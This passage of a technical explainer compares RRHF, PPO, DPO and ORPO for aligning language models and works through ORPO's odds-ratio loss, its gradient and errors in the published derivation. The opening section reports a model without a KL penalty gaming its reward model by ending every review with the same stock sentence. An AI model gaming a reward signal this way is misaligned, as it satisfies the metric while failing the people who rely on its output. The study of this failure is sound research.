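| RRHF, fixed samples only | 0.799 | 32.1 |
| RRHF, fixed samples and the original continuations | 0.861 | 32.1 |
| Online RRHF, no KL penalty | 0.990 | 32.1 |
| PPO, KL penalty | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| Online RRHF, KL penalty | 0.635 | 32.1 |

The near-perfect 0.990 is the worst result in the table because the outputs were repetitive. When Yuan and colleagues read them, they found that the model ended very different reviews with the same sentence, "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone," sometimes twice in a row. Perplexity didn't reveal the problem, because a stock phrase is easy to predict. With the penalty, RRHF led PPO by only 0.009. RRHF with fixed samples also matched PPO's reward at a lower perplexity, and it did better than PPO when the samples included the original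 continuations, which again suggests that RRHF benefits greatly from good outside text.

### Wombat

Yuan and colleagues built their chatbot, Wombat, by training Alpaca with RRHF. In its model card, Alibaba DAMO Academy and Tsinghua University (2023) give a release date of 13 April 2023 and describe ChatGPT as a proxy for human preferences. The prompts came from Alpaca's 52,000 training examples. Each had five answers: two from ChatGPT and one each from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT rated the answers, and Yuan and colleagues could extract usable ratings for 46,000 prompts.

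ChatGPT thus wrote two of the five answers and rated all five. Because RRHF imitates the top-rated answer, Wombat probably learned a lot by copying ChatGPT. Wombat shows that RRHF works with ratings from a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about how RRHF compares with PPO, because no PPO version was trained on the same data.

Yuan and colleagues printed several of Wombat's answers as evidence of its general knowledge and its ability to follow instructions. The answers are fluent but vary in quality. One wrongly places wombats in New Zealand. Another was supposed to help a six-year-old work out 6 + 7 without giving the answer, but it gave the answer in the first sentence.

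### Two outside comparisons

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a related method, PRO, two months after RRHF appeared. PRO also scores answers by average log-probability, but it compares the best answer with all the others at once, then drops it and repeats the comparison with the next best. Song and colleagues, some of whom also worked at Alibaba, tested PRO against RRHF, DPO and RLHF on the Helpful and Harmless data. They used different reward models for training and grading, which removed a main weakness of the original RRHF experiment.

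All the models started from LLaMA-7B. In two of the three conditions, each prompt had an extra answer from Alpaca or ChatGPT. The figures are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training answers | RLHF | RRHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset pair | 48.9 | 52.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Pair and an Alpaca answer | 57.3 | 55.4 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Pair and a ChatGPT answer | 58.7 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

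RRHF beat RLHF in two conditions and lost in the third. Replacing the Alpaca answer with a ChatGPT answer raised RRHF's reward by 7.7 points and RLHF's by only 1.4, probably because RRHF can imitate a strong answer directly. In the first condition, SFT alone scored 48.8, so reinforcement learning added almost nothing, and RRHF may have won there because the RLHF baseline was poorly tuned.

Xu and colleagues tested how well PPO could perform with careful tuning. They noticed that the leading commercial chatbots used PPO while DPO topped many academic benchmarks, and they suspected that researchers were running PPO badly. They tried three changes: normalising the advantages to a common scale within each batch, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the model in training instead of keeping it frozen.

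The dialogue experiment used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which was not used in training, graded the answers. GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting judgments counted as a tie. The table gives each method's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method | Against SFT | Against chosen responses | Reward |
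|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58 won, 13 lost | 57 won, 22 lost | 0.718 |
| Iterated DPO | 54 won, 13 lost | 55 won, 27 lost | 0.678 |
| DPO | 53 won, 16 lost | 55 won, 24 lost | 0.611 |
| SFT | – | – | 0.532 |
| PRO | 34 won, 33 lost | 37 won, 37 lost | 0.529 |
| RRHF | 29 won, 34 lost | 28 won, 39 lost | 0.523 |

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that RRHF matches PPO. The grader was independent, and GPT-4's verdicts agree with the rewards. The three tuning changes explain very little of the gap. PPO scored 0.706 before them and 0.718 after, so it was far ahead of RRHF even without them.

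It is harder to say whether the comparison was fair to RRHF, because the implementation appendix gives settings for DPO and PPO but not for RRHF. If RRHF trained only on the dataset's pairs, as DPO did, the result agrees with the original paper, where RRHF runs starting from Alpaca earned the lowest reward in that condition and did much better with sampled answers. In that case, Xu and colleagues showed that RRHF gains little from a fixed set of pairs, and good sampled answers might have narrowed the gap. DPO, however, did much better than SFT when trained on the dataset's pairs.

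Most of their paper is about DPO, which they test and also object to on theoretical grounds. In one example, a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C, and the only preference in the data is for A over B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as B's probability is zero, so a model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimizes the loss. PPO can't produce that model, because its KL penalty rules out any answer that the reference model never gives.

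RRHF's ranking loss is also zero for this model, so it doesn't penalize the bad solution either. But RRHF also trains the model to imitate A. When the model writes A with probability 0.1, the imitation loss is still 2.3, and it falls to zero only when the model always writes A. The imitation term therefore rules out the bad solution in this small example. It protects a real language model much less, because the number of unseen answers is enormous and training never reaches the exact minimum.

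DPO did worse when its training data didn't resemble the model's own writing. On a safety dataset, DPO starting from an Alpaca-style model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Extra SFT on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own newly labelled answers raised it to 99.9%, but the model's answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

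The gap was widest in programming, where tests could check each solution. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, when it began to produce meaningless code. Tuning PPO mattered far more here than in dialogue. On introductory problems from APPS, another collection, PPO with small batches and without the other changes cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while the tuned version raised it to 44.4%. Xu and colleagues concluded that PPO could surpass the other alignment methods in every case, although plain SFT remained slightly ahead of it on APPS with their 7-billion-parameter model.

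### Later work on the same question

Later researchers have mostly used DPO to represent reward-free methods, so their results bear on RRHF only indirectly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, cite several comparisons, including Xu and colleagues', in which a reward model plus online training beat training on fixed preferences. They find this puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than its training data, and sampling from the language model adds none. They prove that both approaches give the same result under ideal conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

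Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for judging from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the language models that do well by that rule, while a direct method has to learn to write from the preferences themselves. If this is right, RRHF gets part of the benefit when a reward model ranks its samples, but less than PPO gets, because RRHF's samples stop improving. The iterated runs would then recover some of the difference.

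Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show mathematically that neither RLHF nor DPO is better in general. If the reward model or the language model cannot represent the ideal solution, the better method depends on which model is limited and how. In a case they construct, where only a few features determine the true reward, RLHF needs far fewer examples than DPO.

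Results from 2026 are just as mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Helpful and Harmless data, with GPT-4 as judge. PPO beat the chosen responses 45.5% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the SFT model and 51.5% for DPO. Xu and colleagues found the opposite order for PPO and DPO, though here PPO was only a baseline for a new method and may have received less care. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the ranking depended on the model. After SFT, DPO had a higher win rate against the original model than a baseline called "direct reward" on Qwen (82.0% to 73.8%), but a lower one on Gemma (54.2% to 75.9%).

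Hiss and colleagues compared their weighted version of RRHF with DPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On long sums, they ranked the correct solutions by how confident the model was when it wrote them. The model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.6% to 29.3% with RRHF, compared with 16.3% for DPO and 19.4% for SFT.

On school maths problems the order reversed. When a larger model ranked the solutions, DPO reached 75.5%, about five points more than RRHF. DPO also coped better with the bad rankings that had lowered RRHF's accuracy. Its accuracy barely changed with random rankings, at 67.7%, and improved slightly, to 69.3%, with the small model's own misleading rankings. Hiss and colleagues think this is probably because DPO's reference model limits how far training can move the model, while RRHF has only its imitation term to do this.

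## How does ORPO combine imitation and preference training in one loss?

ORPO's loss has an imitation term and a ranking term, like RRHF's, but it needs only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. Hong and colleagues based the design on an experiment that tracked rejected responses during SFT.

### What SFT does to rejected responses

The experiment used OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters that Meta released in 2022. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned it on the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. In each batch they also measured the log-probability of the rejected responses, which were not used for training. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, between roughly −2.5 and −2.2 per token, and the rejected responses were sometimes more probable.

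Hong and colleagues blame the SFT loss, a form of cross-entropy. At each position, this loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it penalizes other tokens only indirectly, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the chosen response begins with "Certainly" and the rejected one with "Sure", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. SFT pushes the model's raw score for "Certainly" up with a strength of 0.7 and its score for "Sure" down with a strength of 0.2.

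But tokens compete this way only at positions in the chosen response. Every later token of the rejected response follows "Sure", a context that does not occur in SFT on this example. The SFT loss therefore does not constrain most of the rejected response.

The probabilities of those later tokens change anyway, because the model uses the same parameters for all text. A small training step on the chosen response changes the log-probability of the rejected one in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. This dot product measures how much the parameter changes that raise one response's probability also raise the other's. Two chatbot replies to the same prompt share a format, a topic and many words, so training the model to imitate one usually makes both more probable.

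A model that has only seen raw text has to make all kinds of chatbot replies more probable before it can write a good one, so the rise isn't a fault in itself. But SFT does little to separate good replies from bad ones. One small model and one dataset are limited evidence for a general rule, but the BRIO study had found the same problem in a summarisation model trained by imitation.

### Unlikelihood training

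Researchers had already added penalties to imitation to fix a different problem, which was that language models repeat themselves. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) studied why this happens in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

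Their method, unlikelihood training, picks out tokens that the model should avoid at each step, such as those that have already appeared. For each such token c, it adds a penalty to the usual imitation loss:

−α log(1 − p(c))

Here p(c) is the probability the model gives the token, and α sets the weight of the penalty. With α = 1, the penalty is 0.01 when p(c) is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.9.

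*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019), the closest forerunner of ORPO, applied this penalty to whole replies. Using dialogue data labelled for contradictions, it trained a model to imitate the coherent replies and penalised every token in the contradictory ones, which made the model more consistent. The paper also used unlikelihood training to reduce repetition. On questions that call for long answers, this cut the share of repeated word sequences from 61.7% to 5.5%, and human judges preferred the new answers.

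Penalising a bad reply token by token pushes hardest on the tokens the model finds most predictable, because the push on a token's log-probability is α p/(1 − p). In a contradictory sentence, many of those tokens are harmless words such as "the". ORPO's penalty instead depends on the average log-probability of the rejected response, so it pushes down the log-probability of every token in that response equally hard, including the harmless ones.

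ORPO also compares the rejected response with the chosen one, and its penalty shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whereas the penalty of Li and colleagues depends only on the bad reply. Hong and colleagues cite both unlikelihood papers as motivation and point out that ORPO doesn't require anyone to list forbidden tokens, because each prompt comes with its own rejected response.

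### The odds and the loss

In ORPO, P(y | x) stands for the exponential of a response's average log-probability. ORPO converts P to odds, and compares the chosen response y_c with the rejected response y_r by dividing one by the other:

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

OR = odds(y_c | x) / odds(y_r | x)

ORPO calculates a response's odds from P, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so the odds are a score and don't predict how often the model will write that response. Hong and colleagues explain that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to, which would be true if P were the probability of the whole response. A 100-token response with P = 0.5 has odds of 1, but the chance that the model writes exactly that response is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

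The full loss is

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ L_OR

L_OR = −log σ(log OR)

L_SFT is the imitation loss on the chosen response. Hong and colleagues average it over tokens, so it equals −log P(y_c | x) and is on the same scale as the preference term. This also avoids the ambiguity in RRHF's formula. The preference term has the same form as DPO's loss and the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, and scores each response by its log odds. Hong and colleagues chose odds over plain probabilities because they expected odds to suppress rejected responses less severely.

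Writing out the log odds ratio shows the connection with unlikelihood training:

log OR = [log P(y_c | x) − log(1 − P(y_c | x))] − [log P(y_r | x) − log(1 − P(y_r | x))]

The last part contains log(1 − P(y_r | x)), which is the unlikelihood expression applied to a whole response instead of a token.

Suppose the model ranks a pair wrongly, with an average log-probability of −1.0 for the chosen response and −0.8 for the rejected one.

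| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| P | 0.368 | 0.449 |
| Odds | 0.582 | 0.816 |
| Log odds | −0.541 | −0.203 |

The log odds ratio is −0.541 − (−0.203) = −0.338. Applying the logistic function gives 0.416, so the preference loss is −log 0.416 = 0.876. If the two responses had equal scores, the preference loss would be 0.693, and if their scores were swapped, it would be 0.538. The imitation loss is 1.0, so with λ = 0.1 the total is 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.876 ≈ 1.09.

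### How the loss moves the two responses

The gradient shows how strongly each term of the loss affects the model's update. Let s_c and s_r be the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, P_c and P_r their exponentials, and z the log odds ratio.

The first step is to differentiate the outer function. The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). Since z is the logarithm of OR, σ(−z) equals 1/(1 + OR), which Hong and colleagues call δ:

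δ = 1 / (1 + OR)

The log odds of a single response are s − log(1 − eˢ). Their derivative with respect to s is 1 + eˢ/(1 − eˢ), which simplifies to 1/(1 − P), where P = eˢ.

The chain rule combines the two results, with ∇ standing for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters:

∇L_OR = −δ × [∇s_c / (1 − P_c) − ∇s_r / (1 − P_r)]

The imitation term adds −∇s_c, so the whole gradient is

∇L_ORPO = −[1 + λδ / (1 − P_c)] ∇s_c + [λδ / (1 − P_r)] ∇s_r

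Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises s_c and lowers s_r.

The factor δ depends on how well the model ranks the pair. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has far higher odds, 0.5 when the odds are equal, and close to 0 when the chosen response has far higher odds. The preference term's effect therefore shrinks gradually as the ranking improves, as it does in DPO.

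The factor 1/(1 − P) grows with P, the probability the model assigns to a response. It is 1.1 when P is 0.1, 2 when P is 0.5 and 10 when P is 0.9. The log-probabilities in the OPT-350M experiment correspond to a P of only about 0.1, so the factor would have made almost no difference there.

In the worked example, OR is 0.713 and δ is 0.584. The preference term pulls the chosen response up with a strength of 0.584 × 1.58 = 0.92 and pushes the rejected one down with a strength of 0.584 × 1.82 = 1.06. Multiplying by λ = 0.1 and adding the imitation term gives:

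| | Imitation | Preference × 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull up on the chosen response | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Push down on the rejected response | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

These strengths apply to the average log-probabilities. At this setting ORPO is mostly SFT, and it pulls up the chosen response about ten times as strongly as it pushes down the rejected one. RRHF with an averaged imitation loss would act more strongly on the same pair, pulling up the chosen response with a strength of 2 and pushing down the rejected one with a strength of 1.

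If the two averages could move independently at these rates, they would meet at about −0.82, with nearly all the change in the chosen response's average. The OPT-350M experiment showed that they can't move independently in a real model. Suppose the two gradients have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, so that raising one response by 1 also raises the other by 0.5. The table compares SFT with ORPO for a small step, in relative units.

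| | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | +1.04 | +0.44 | +0.60 |

The rejected response still becomes more probable under ORPO, but more slowly, and the gap in favour of the chosen response grows 20% faster. The rejected response would become less probable only if the cosine similarity were below about 0.1. This fits what Hong and colleagues observed with a larger model, Mistral 7B, where the log-probabilities of rejected responses did not fall at λ = 0.1. Those log-probabilities did fall when they trained OPT-350M with λ = 1.

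### Two errors in the published gradient

Hong and colleagues posted their paper on 12 March 2024 and revised it two days later. The March version's explanation of the gradient contains two errors that can confuse readers trying to follow the derivation.

One error in the ORPO paper is a missing minus sign. The paper gives the gradient of L_OR as δ multiplied by the bracket above, when it should be the negative of that. Training with the printed gradient would lower the probability of the chosen response and raise that of the rejected one. The error comes from the first line of the derivation, which differentiates log σ instead of −log σ. The version that Hong and colleagues published in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, still lacks the sign. The mistake doesn't affect actual training, because the software computes the gradient from the loss.

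The other error concerns the factor 1/(1 − P), which grows as P rises. In March, Hong and colleagues wrote that it amplifies the gradient when P is low. They corrected this to "high" in the EMNLP version and restored a sign missing from an intermediate line in the March appendix.

Both versions go on to claim that the factor speeds up learning of the chosen response as that response becomes more probable. This overlooks δ, which shrinks at the same time. Multiplying the two factors gives the preference term's pull on the chosen response, before λ:

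δ / (1 − P_c) = odds_r × (1 + odds_c) / (odds_c + odds_r)

The pull lies between 1 and odds_r, whatever the value of odds_c. If P_c rises from 0.368 to 0.9 in the worked example and P_r stays the same, 1/(1 − P_c) grows from 1.58 to 10, but δ falls from 0.584 to 0.083. Their product, the pull, drops slightly from 0.92 to 0.83. It would increase with P_c only if P_r were above 0.5.

The amplification does matter for the rejected response. If P_r were 0.9 and P_c stayed at 0.368, δ would be 0.94 and the push on the rejected response would be 9.4, or 0.94 after multiplying by λ = 0.1. ORPO therefore pushes hardest against a rejected response when P_r is high.

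### One training step in code

EasyDeL (2025), an open-source training library, has a compact implementation. Leaving aside the details of distributing the work over several chips, one step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Stack all the chosen examples on top of all the rejected ones, and run the model once on the whole stack.
2. Look up the log-probability of each actual next token. Ignore the padding that makes the sequences equally long, and average the rest to get s_c and s_r for each pair.
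3. Compute the imitation loss on the chosen half of the stack.
4. Compute the log odds ratio as (s_c − s_r) − [log1p(−exp(s_c)) − log1p(−exp(s_r))].
5. Take log σ of the result, average it over the batch, multiply by λ and subtract it from the imitation loss.
6. Let the software differentiate this loss, and update the parameters.

log1p(u) in the fourth step computes log(1 + u) accurately when u is close to zero. If P is 10⁻⁹, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 1 − P to 1, so log(1 − P) evaluates to 0, whereas log1p(−P) returns the correct −10⁻⁹.

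The formula log1p(−exp(s)) can still fail when P = exp(s) is close to 1, where an error does more damage than when P is close to 0. If the model is almost certain of a response, exp(s) can round to exactly 1, and log1p(−1) is minus infinity, which ruins the update. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, this happens once P exceeds about 0.998, which is plausible for a one-word answer. Converting s to 32 bits first makes the problem very rare. A more robust formula is log(−expm1(s)), where expm1(s) computes eˢ − 1 without first rounding eˢ. For s = −10⁻⁸, it gives the correct value of about −18.4.

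EasyDeL also departs from the published loss, which can change the balance between its terms. For ordinary chat models, its imitation loss covers the tokens of both the prompt and the chosen response. If the prompt has 300 tokens and the response has 100, averaging over all 400 reduces the imitation term's pull on the response's average log-probability from 1 to 0.25. The preference term keeps its full strength if it counts only response tokens. In the worked example, the total pull on the chosen response then falls from 1.09 to 0.34, while the push on the rejected one stays at 0.11. With the same λ of 0.1, the push is therefore about three times as large relative to the pull.

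The names of the settings can also be confusing. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer*, part of the TRL library, the setting `beta` is the paper's λ, which the original ORPO code calls `alpha`. Its default is 0.1, also a common value for DPO's β, but DPO's β scales the score difference inside σ, while ORPO's λ multiplies the whole preference loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), which also tests ORPO after a separate SFT stage, adds a β to ORPO that works like DPO's.

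The trainer's progress measures are also easy to misread. In the worked example, `log_odds_chosen` would be −0.338, which is the log odds ratio itself, while `log_odds_ratio` would be −0.876, its value after applying log σ. The "reward margin" would be 0.1 × (−1.0 + 0.8) = −0.02. Hugging Face describes a rising margin as a sign that the model is improving, but the margin also rises if both responses become less probable and the rejected one falls faster. The imitation loss, reported as `nll_loss`, shows whether the chosen response is becoming more probable.

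## Why does ORPO compare odds instead of probabilities?

ORPO scores each response by its log odds, log P − log(1 − P). A simpler score would be log P itself, the average log-probability. The preference term would then depend on the probability ratio:

PR = P_c / P_r

Hong and colleagues decided against using the probability ratio because they expected it to suppress rejected responses too strongly. They considered it suitable for methods such as DPO, where the model has already learned the task through SFT. In ORPO, the model learns the task and the preferences at the same time.

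### The argument from spread

Whether ORPO uses the odds ratio or the probability ratio, the ratio enters the loss as −log σ(log ratio), which falls as the ratio grows. A modest gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses is enough for a low loss if the log ratio grows quickly with that gap, but if it grows slowly, training has to push the rejected response's probability much further down.

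To compare odds ratios with probability ratios, Hong and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and plotted the log of each ratio. They multiplied the log probability ratio by a β of 1.0 in one version of the plot and 0.2 in another, and left the log odds ratio unscaled. The log odds ratios spread much more widely than the log probability ratios, which clustered near zero.

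The spreads also follow from standard formulas. The log of a uniform draw has variance 1, so the difference between two independent logs has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. Multiplying that difference by a β of 0.2 reduces its standard deviation to 0.28. The log odds of a uniform draw have variance π²/3, so the difference between two independent log odds has variance 2π²/3, or about 6.6, and standard deviation 2.57.

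To see the effect on training, suppose the chosen response in one pair stays at an average log-probability of −1.0. The table shows how far the rejected response's average log-probability must fall to bring the preference loss down to 0.1.

| Score in the loss | Rejected average log-probability | Rejected P |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds ratio | −2.85 | 0.058 |
| Log probability ratio, β = 1 | −3.25 | 0.039 |
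| Log probability ratio, β = 0.2 | −12.26 | 0.000005 |
| Log probability ratio, β = 1.8 | −2.25 | 0.105 |

Hong and colleagues also trained a model with each ratio on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with answers rated by GPT-4. With the probability ratio, the log-probabilities of rejected responses quickly fell below −4, meaning a typical token had a probability under 2%. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had started to overfit. Hong and colleagues warn that suppressing rejected responses this strongly could lead the model to produce degenerate text. This is plausible, since rejected responses consist mostly of ordinary language that good answers also use.

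### Would a larger β do the same?

The contrast is extreme only at β = 0.2. Hong and colleagues took β scaling from methods that use probability ratios, but DPO applies β to total log-probabilities. If both responses have 100 tokens, a β of 0.2 on the totals has the same effect as a β of 20 on the averages.

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues published two months after ORPO, is a closer comparison because it applies a probability ratio to averages:

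L_SimPO = −log σ(β s_c − β s_r − γ)

As before, s_c and s_r are the average log-probabilities, and γ is a fixed margin. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), which breaks preference losses down into their components, used a β of 10 for SimPO.

In the simulation, a β of about 1.8 gives the log probability ratio the same variance as the log odds ratio. With this β, the probability ratio in the table suppresses the rejected response less than the odds ratio does. The simulation therefore shows a difference in scale, which adjusting β can remove.

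The training comparison is also inconclusive, because Hong and colleagues don't give the β they used for the probability ratio, and they compare log-probabilities without testing the quality of the two models' text. How fast training suppresses a response depends on the gradient, not the spread. The gradient is shown here as the preference term's push on the rejected response before multiplying by λ, with the chosen response again at −1.0.

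| Rejected average log-probability | Odds ratio | Probability ratio, β = 1 | Probability ratio, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.06 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| −2.0 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| −4.0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The odds-ratio loss has a strong gradient at first, which then nearly vanishes. A probability-ratio loss with a small β has a weak gradient that barely shrinks, so it could suppress rejected responses to an extreme degree over a long training run. However, this weak, persistent gradient doesn't explain why the probabilities of rejected responses fell so quickly in the experiment.

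The odds ratio isn't mild at every setting. When Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with λ = 1.0, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable.

Gorbatovski and colleagues, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, multiplied the log odds ratio by a coefficient β and tuned it. In their chat and summarisation tests, the best values were between 0.2 and 0.7. A β of 0.5 reduces the variance in the uniform simulation from 6.6 to 1.6, below that of the plain log probability ratio. The best settings thus removed much of the wide spread that Hong and colleagues saw as an advantage. However, these models had been through a separate SFT stage, so the result may not apply to ORPO's single-stage training.

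### When the two ratios nearly coincide

The two log ratios differ by one term:

log OR = log PR + log[(1 − P_r) / (1 − P_c)]

When both probabilities are small, the extra term is close to zero. In the following table, the chosen response always has 1.25 times the P of the rejected one.

| Chosen P | Rejected P | Log probability ratio | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.223 | 0.225 |
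| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.405 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.223 | 1.253 |

The simulation draws probabilities uniformly, so a P of 0.9 is as common as a P of 0.1. In the OPT-350M experiment that motivated ORPO, P was only about 0.1. If the simulation drew probabilities between 0 and 0.1, the variance would be 2 for the log probability ratio and about 2.1 for the log odds ratio, and the plot would show almost no difference between them. The choice of ratio matters more when the model gives both responses a high P.

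The odds ratio differs from the probability ratio because ORPO averages over tokens. The true probability P of a 100-token response is so small that 1 − P is practically 1. If ORPO used P instead of the average, the odds would nearly equal the probability, and the two ratios would be nearly the same.

### ORPO as a probability ratio with a changing β

Zhao and colleagues make the connection between the two ratios more precise. They show that ORPO's preference loss has an upper bound:

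L_OR ≤ −log σ( (s_c − s_r) / (1 − P_r) )

The right-hand side is a SimPO loss with no margin and with β = 1 / (1 − P_r). They describe ORPO as a version of DPO that has no reference model, averages over tokens and sets β separately for each pair. This β is never below 1, so the probability-ratio version with β = 0.2 is a poor test of how ORPO would behave without the odds.

Plotted against s, the log odds have slope 1 / (1 − P), which increases as s rises. The curve therefore lies above its tangent at s_r, which gives the bound. Zhao and colleagues assume that the model already ranks the pair correctly, but the curve lies above the tangent on both sides of s_r, so the bound also holds for wrongly ranked pairs.

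For the wrongly ranked pair in the earlier example, with average log-probabilities of −1.0 and −0.8, the exact loss is 0.876 and the bound is 0.891. The approximation gets worse as the two responses' probabilities move apart. With P_c = 0.9 and P_r = 0.5, the loss is 0.105 and the bound is 0.269.

Some indirect evidence suggests that varying β between examples helps. Zhao and colleagues added a scaling factor to their method that depends on how uncertain a reference model is about the two responses, which raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.5% to 51.7%. Their factor is quite different from 1 / (1 − P_r), so the result doesn't show that ORPO's implied scaling is useful.

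### Is the separate imitation term redundant?

Gorbatovski and colleagues rewrite the preference term in a way that raises a different question, whether ORPO needs its imitation term. Since σ(log OR) equals OR / (1 + OR), it also equals odds_c / (odds_c + odds_r). Multiplying the top and bottom by (1 − P_c)(1 − P_r) gives

σ(log OR) = P_c(1 − P_r) / [P_c(1 − P_r) + P_r(1 − P_c)]

Taking the negative logarithm gives

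L_OR = −log P_c − log(1 − P_r) + log[P_c(1 − P_r) + P_r(1 − P_c)]

L_OR can be pictured with two biased coins that land heads with probabilities P_c and P_r. It is the negative log of the probability that the first coin shows heads, given that exactly one of them does. This equals −log P_c − log(1 − P_r) + log(probability that exactly one coin shows heads), which in the worked example is 1.00 + 0.60 − 0.72 = 0.88.

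The first part, −log P_c, is the imitation loss on the chosen response, which is why Gorbatovski and colleagues call the separate SFT term "potentially redundant". But the last part cancels the first as P_r approaches zero, because the expression in square brackets then approaches P_c. The whole loss therefore approaches zero whatever the value of P_c.

The preference term's gradient also shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely. When the chosen response has a log probability of −1.0, the preference term pulls it up with a strength of 0.92 if the rejected response is at −0.8, 0.34 if it is at −2.0, and 0.05 if it is at −4.0. The SFT term pulls with a strength of 1 in all three cases. If P_c is 0.01 and P_r is 0.0001, the model ranks the pair almost perfectly but would hardly ever write the chosen response, so the preference loss is about 0.01 while the SFT loss is still 4.6.

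In ORPO's single stage, then, the SFT term continues to guide the model after the preference term stops doing so. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the SFT term as an anchor that plays the same role as a KL penalty. The comparison is loose, because the SFT term draws the model towards the chosen responses in the data, whereas a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point.

The case for dropping the imitation term is much stronger if a separate SFT stage comes first. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and got a length-controlled win rate of 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with the preference term alone, compared with 13.4% when they kept the imitation term. The model still needed to learn by imitation first, because applying preference terms alone to the base model gave much worse results than applying them after even a small amount of SFT.

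Zhao and colleagues found something similar with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Adding an imitation loss with a weight (λ) of only 0.1 to a length-normalised version of DPO lowered the win rate from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the drop was just one point.

### ASFT, which scores the two responses separately

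Removing the last part of the rewritten preference term leaves the loss of another method, Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, score the chosen and rejected responses separately:

L_ASFT = L_SFT + λ[−log P_c − log(1 − P_r)]

They call the weight β, but it has the same role as λ in ORPO. The loss amounts to SFT with a weight of 1 + λ, plus an unlikelihood penalty on the whole rejected response.

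The terms in brackets always pull the chosen response up with a strength of 1 and push the rejected one down with a strength equal to its odds, however well the model ranks the pair. If the average log-probability is −1.0 for the chosen response and −4.0 for the rejected one, the upward pull on the chosen response is 1 in ASFT's preference term and 0.05 in ORPO's.

ORPO's loss can never exceed ASFT's at the same λ. ORPO has an extra term, the log of the chance that exactly one coin shows heads, and the log of a probability can't be positive. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that minimising ASFT's loss also minimises ORPO's. This is true in the limit where P_c reaches 1 and P_r reaches 0, but not at every step before that. If P_c rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while P_r rises from 0.01 to 0.3, ASFT's preference term falls from 2.31 to 1.05, but ORPO's rises from 0.09 to 0.36.

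Wang and colleagues designed ASFT because they argue that training with any Bradley-Terry loss lowers the probability of the rejected response faster than it raises that of the chosen one. They base this on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities. If the chosen response has probability 0.4, the rejected one has probability 0.1, and β = 1, the derivatives are −0.5 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one, which is four times as large in magnitude.

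But training adjusts the model's parameters, not the two probabilities directly, and the imbalance depends on which variable the derivatives are taken with respect to. With respect to log-probabilities, both derivatives have a size of 0.2. The criticism applies even less to ORPO. Because of the factor 1 / (1 − P), its preference term pushes the chosen response up more strongly than it pushes the rejected one down whenever P_c is larger than P_r, and the SFT term pushes the chosen response up further.

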